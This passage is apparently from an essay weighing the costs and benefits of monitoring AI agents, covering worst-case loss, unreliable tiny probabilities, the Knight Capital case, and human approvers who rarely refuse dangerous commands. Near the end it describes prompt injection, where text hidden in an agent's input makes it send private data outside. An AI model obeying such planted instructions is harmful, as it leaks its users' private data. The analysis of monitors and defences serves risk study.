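Brown and Cox suggest robust optimisation, which means listing the probabilities that could reasonably be true and choosing the option with the smallest worst-case expected loss. The choice depends heavily on the list. If the list includes a d of zero but H stays fixed at $1 million, having no monitor always has the smallest worst-case loss. But fraudsters who learn that nobody is checking will probably send more claims. If they tripled their claims, having no monitor would cost $3 million, and the hosted monitor would have the smaller worst-case loss, at $1.7 million. A visible monitor may also deter some fraudsters, which would lower k, possibly below zero.

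### Harm too large to average

A one in 10,000 chance each year of a $10 billion disaster has the same expected cost as $1 million of small frauds every year, so the formula gives both the same H. But a company can absorb the frauds and learn from them, while the disaster would bankrupt it and leave others to bear most of the loss. If the harm is deaths, putting a dollar price on it also hides a moral choice. Srivastava keeps such harms out of the sum and lets a company declare some of them unacceptable whatever their expected cost.

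Very small probabilities are also unreliable. Suppose a developer argues that an agent could cause a catastrophe only if a monitor and an access limit both failed, and calculates a chance of one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure holds only if the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

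P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

If the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000 when it is wrong, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from possible mistakes in the argument. Improving the monitor would hardly reduce the total. A second argument that doesn't depend on the first, such as one based on a physical limit on what the agent can reach, would help more.

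*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that very high stakes can justify precautions even when the probabilities are low and rough. It also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that if tiny probabilities count, anyone can forbid almost anything by claiming a large enough disaster. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That reply doesn't support a supplier who cites the end of the world to sell a monitor for a refund agent. The argument from high stakes also applies to the monitor, which may itself contribute to a catastrophe if having it leads a company to connect a dangerous model to important systems.

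### When the costs are worth paying

The argument for a monitor is strongest when the possible harm is large, because most of the monitor's costs don't grow with the harm. On the invented figures, the gain from the hosted monitor is 48 per cent of H, minus $400,000. If H is $10 million instead of $1 million, the gain is $4.4 million, and a few more hours of outage hardly matter.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes this argument with Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose faulty software lost over $400 million in under an hour in 2012. It estimates that emergency stops and human approval of unusual orders would have reduced the expected loss to about $74 million, 83 per cent less than the firm lost. Even at $5 million a year, the top of the paper's cost range, this oversight would pay for itself if such an accident would otherwise happen about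 once every 70 years.

The 83 per cent figure depends on an assumed chance that the controls would fail, and Knight Capital is an example chosen in hindsight. On the same assumptions, better testing before release would have reduced the expected loss to $45 million, so oversight wasn't necessarily the best first purchase. But a firm could pay for both, and neither would cost much compared with the loss.

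Human approval, the realistic alternative to a monitor, may also be worse than it looks. Anthropic found that users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and that testers who had seen 50 or more requests refused only about 5 per cent of dangerous commands. A company that rejects an automated monitor because it misses one dangerous command in ten may be choosing human approval that misses nearly all of them.

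### When to leave the monitor out

A company should first ask whether it can remove the danger instead of monitoring for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* uses Simon Willison's example of an agent that can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages to the outside world. An attacker can hide an instruction in the text that makes the agent send out the private data. Filters recognise about 95 per cent of known attack patterns, which Willison calls "a failing grade" in security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this route completely.

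Suppose the invented company stops its agent from paying into new bank accounts, which halves the yearly harm to $500,000. This adds no new supplier, log or source of outages. The total is lower than the hosted monitor's $920,000 as long as the lost convenience costs less than $420,000 a year.

The comparison also depends on what the company would really do without the monitor. If it would never run the agent unmonitored, the baseline harm is zero, not $1 million, and buying the monitor so that it can run the agent adds $920,000 of harm a year. The agent may still be worth running if it earns more than that, but the company can't describe the purchase as a reduction in risk.

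If the company kept the hosted monitor as an extra precaution after removing a dangerous function, total risk would be $660,000, which is $160,000 more than without the monitor. This assumes that the monitor's other costs and the values of d and k stay the same. The passive monitor with redacted logs would still reduce the risk by about $92,000.
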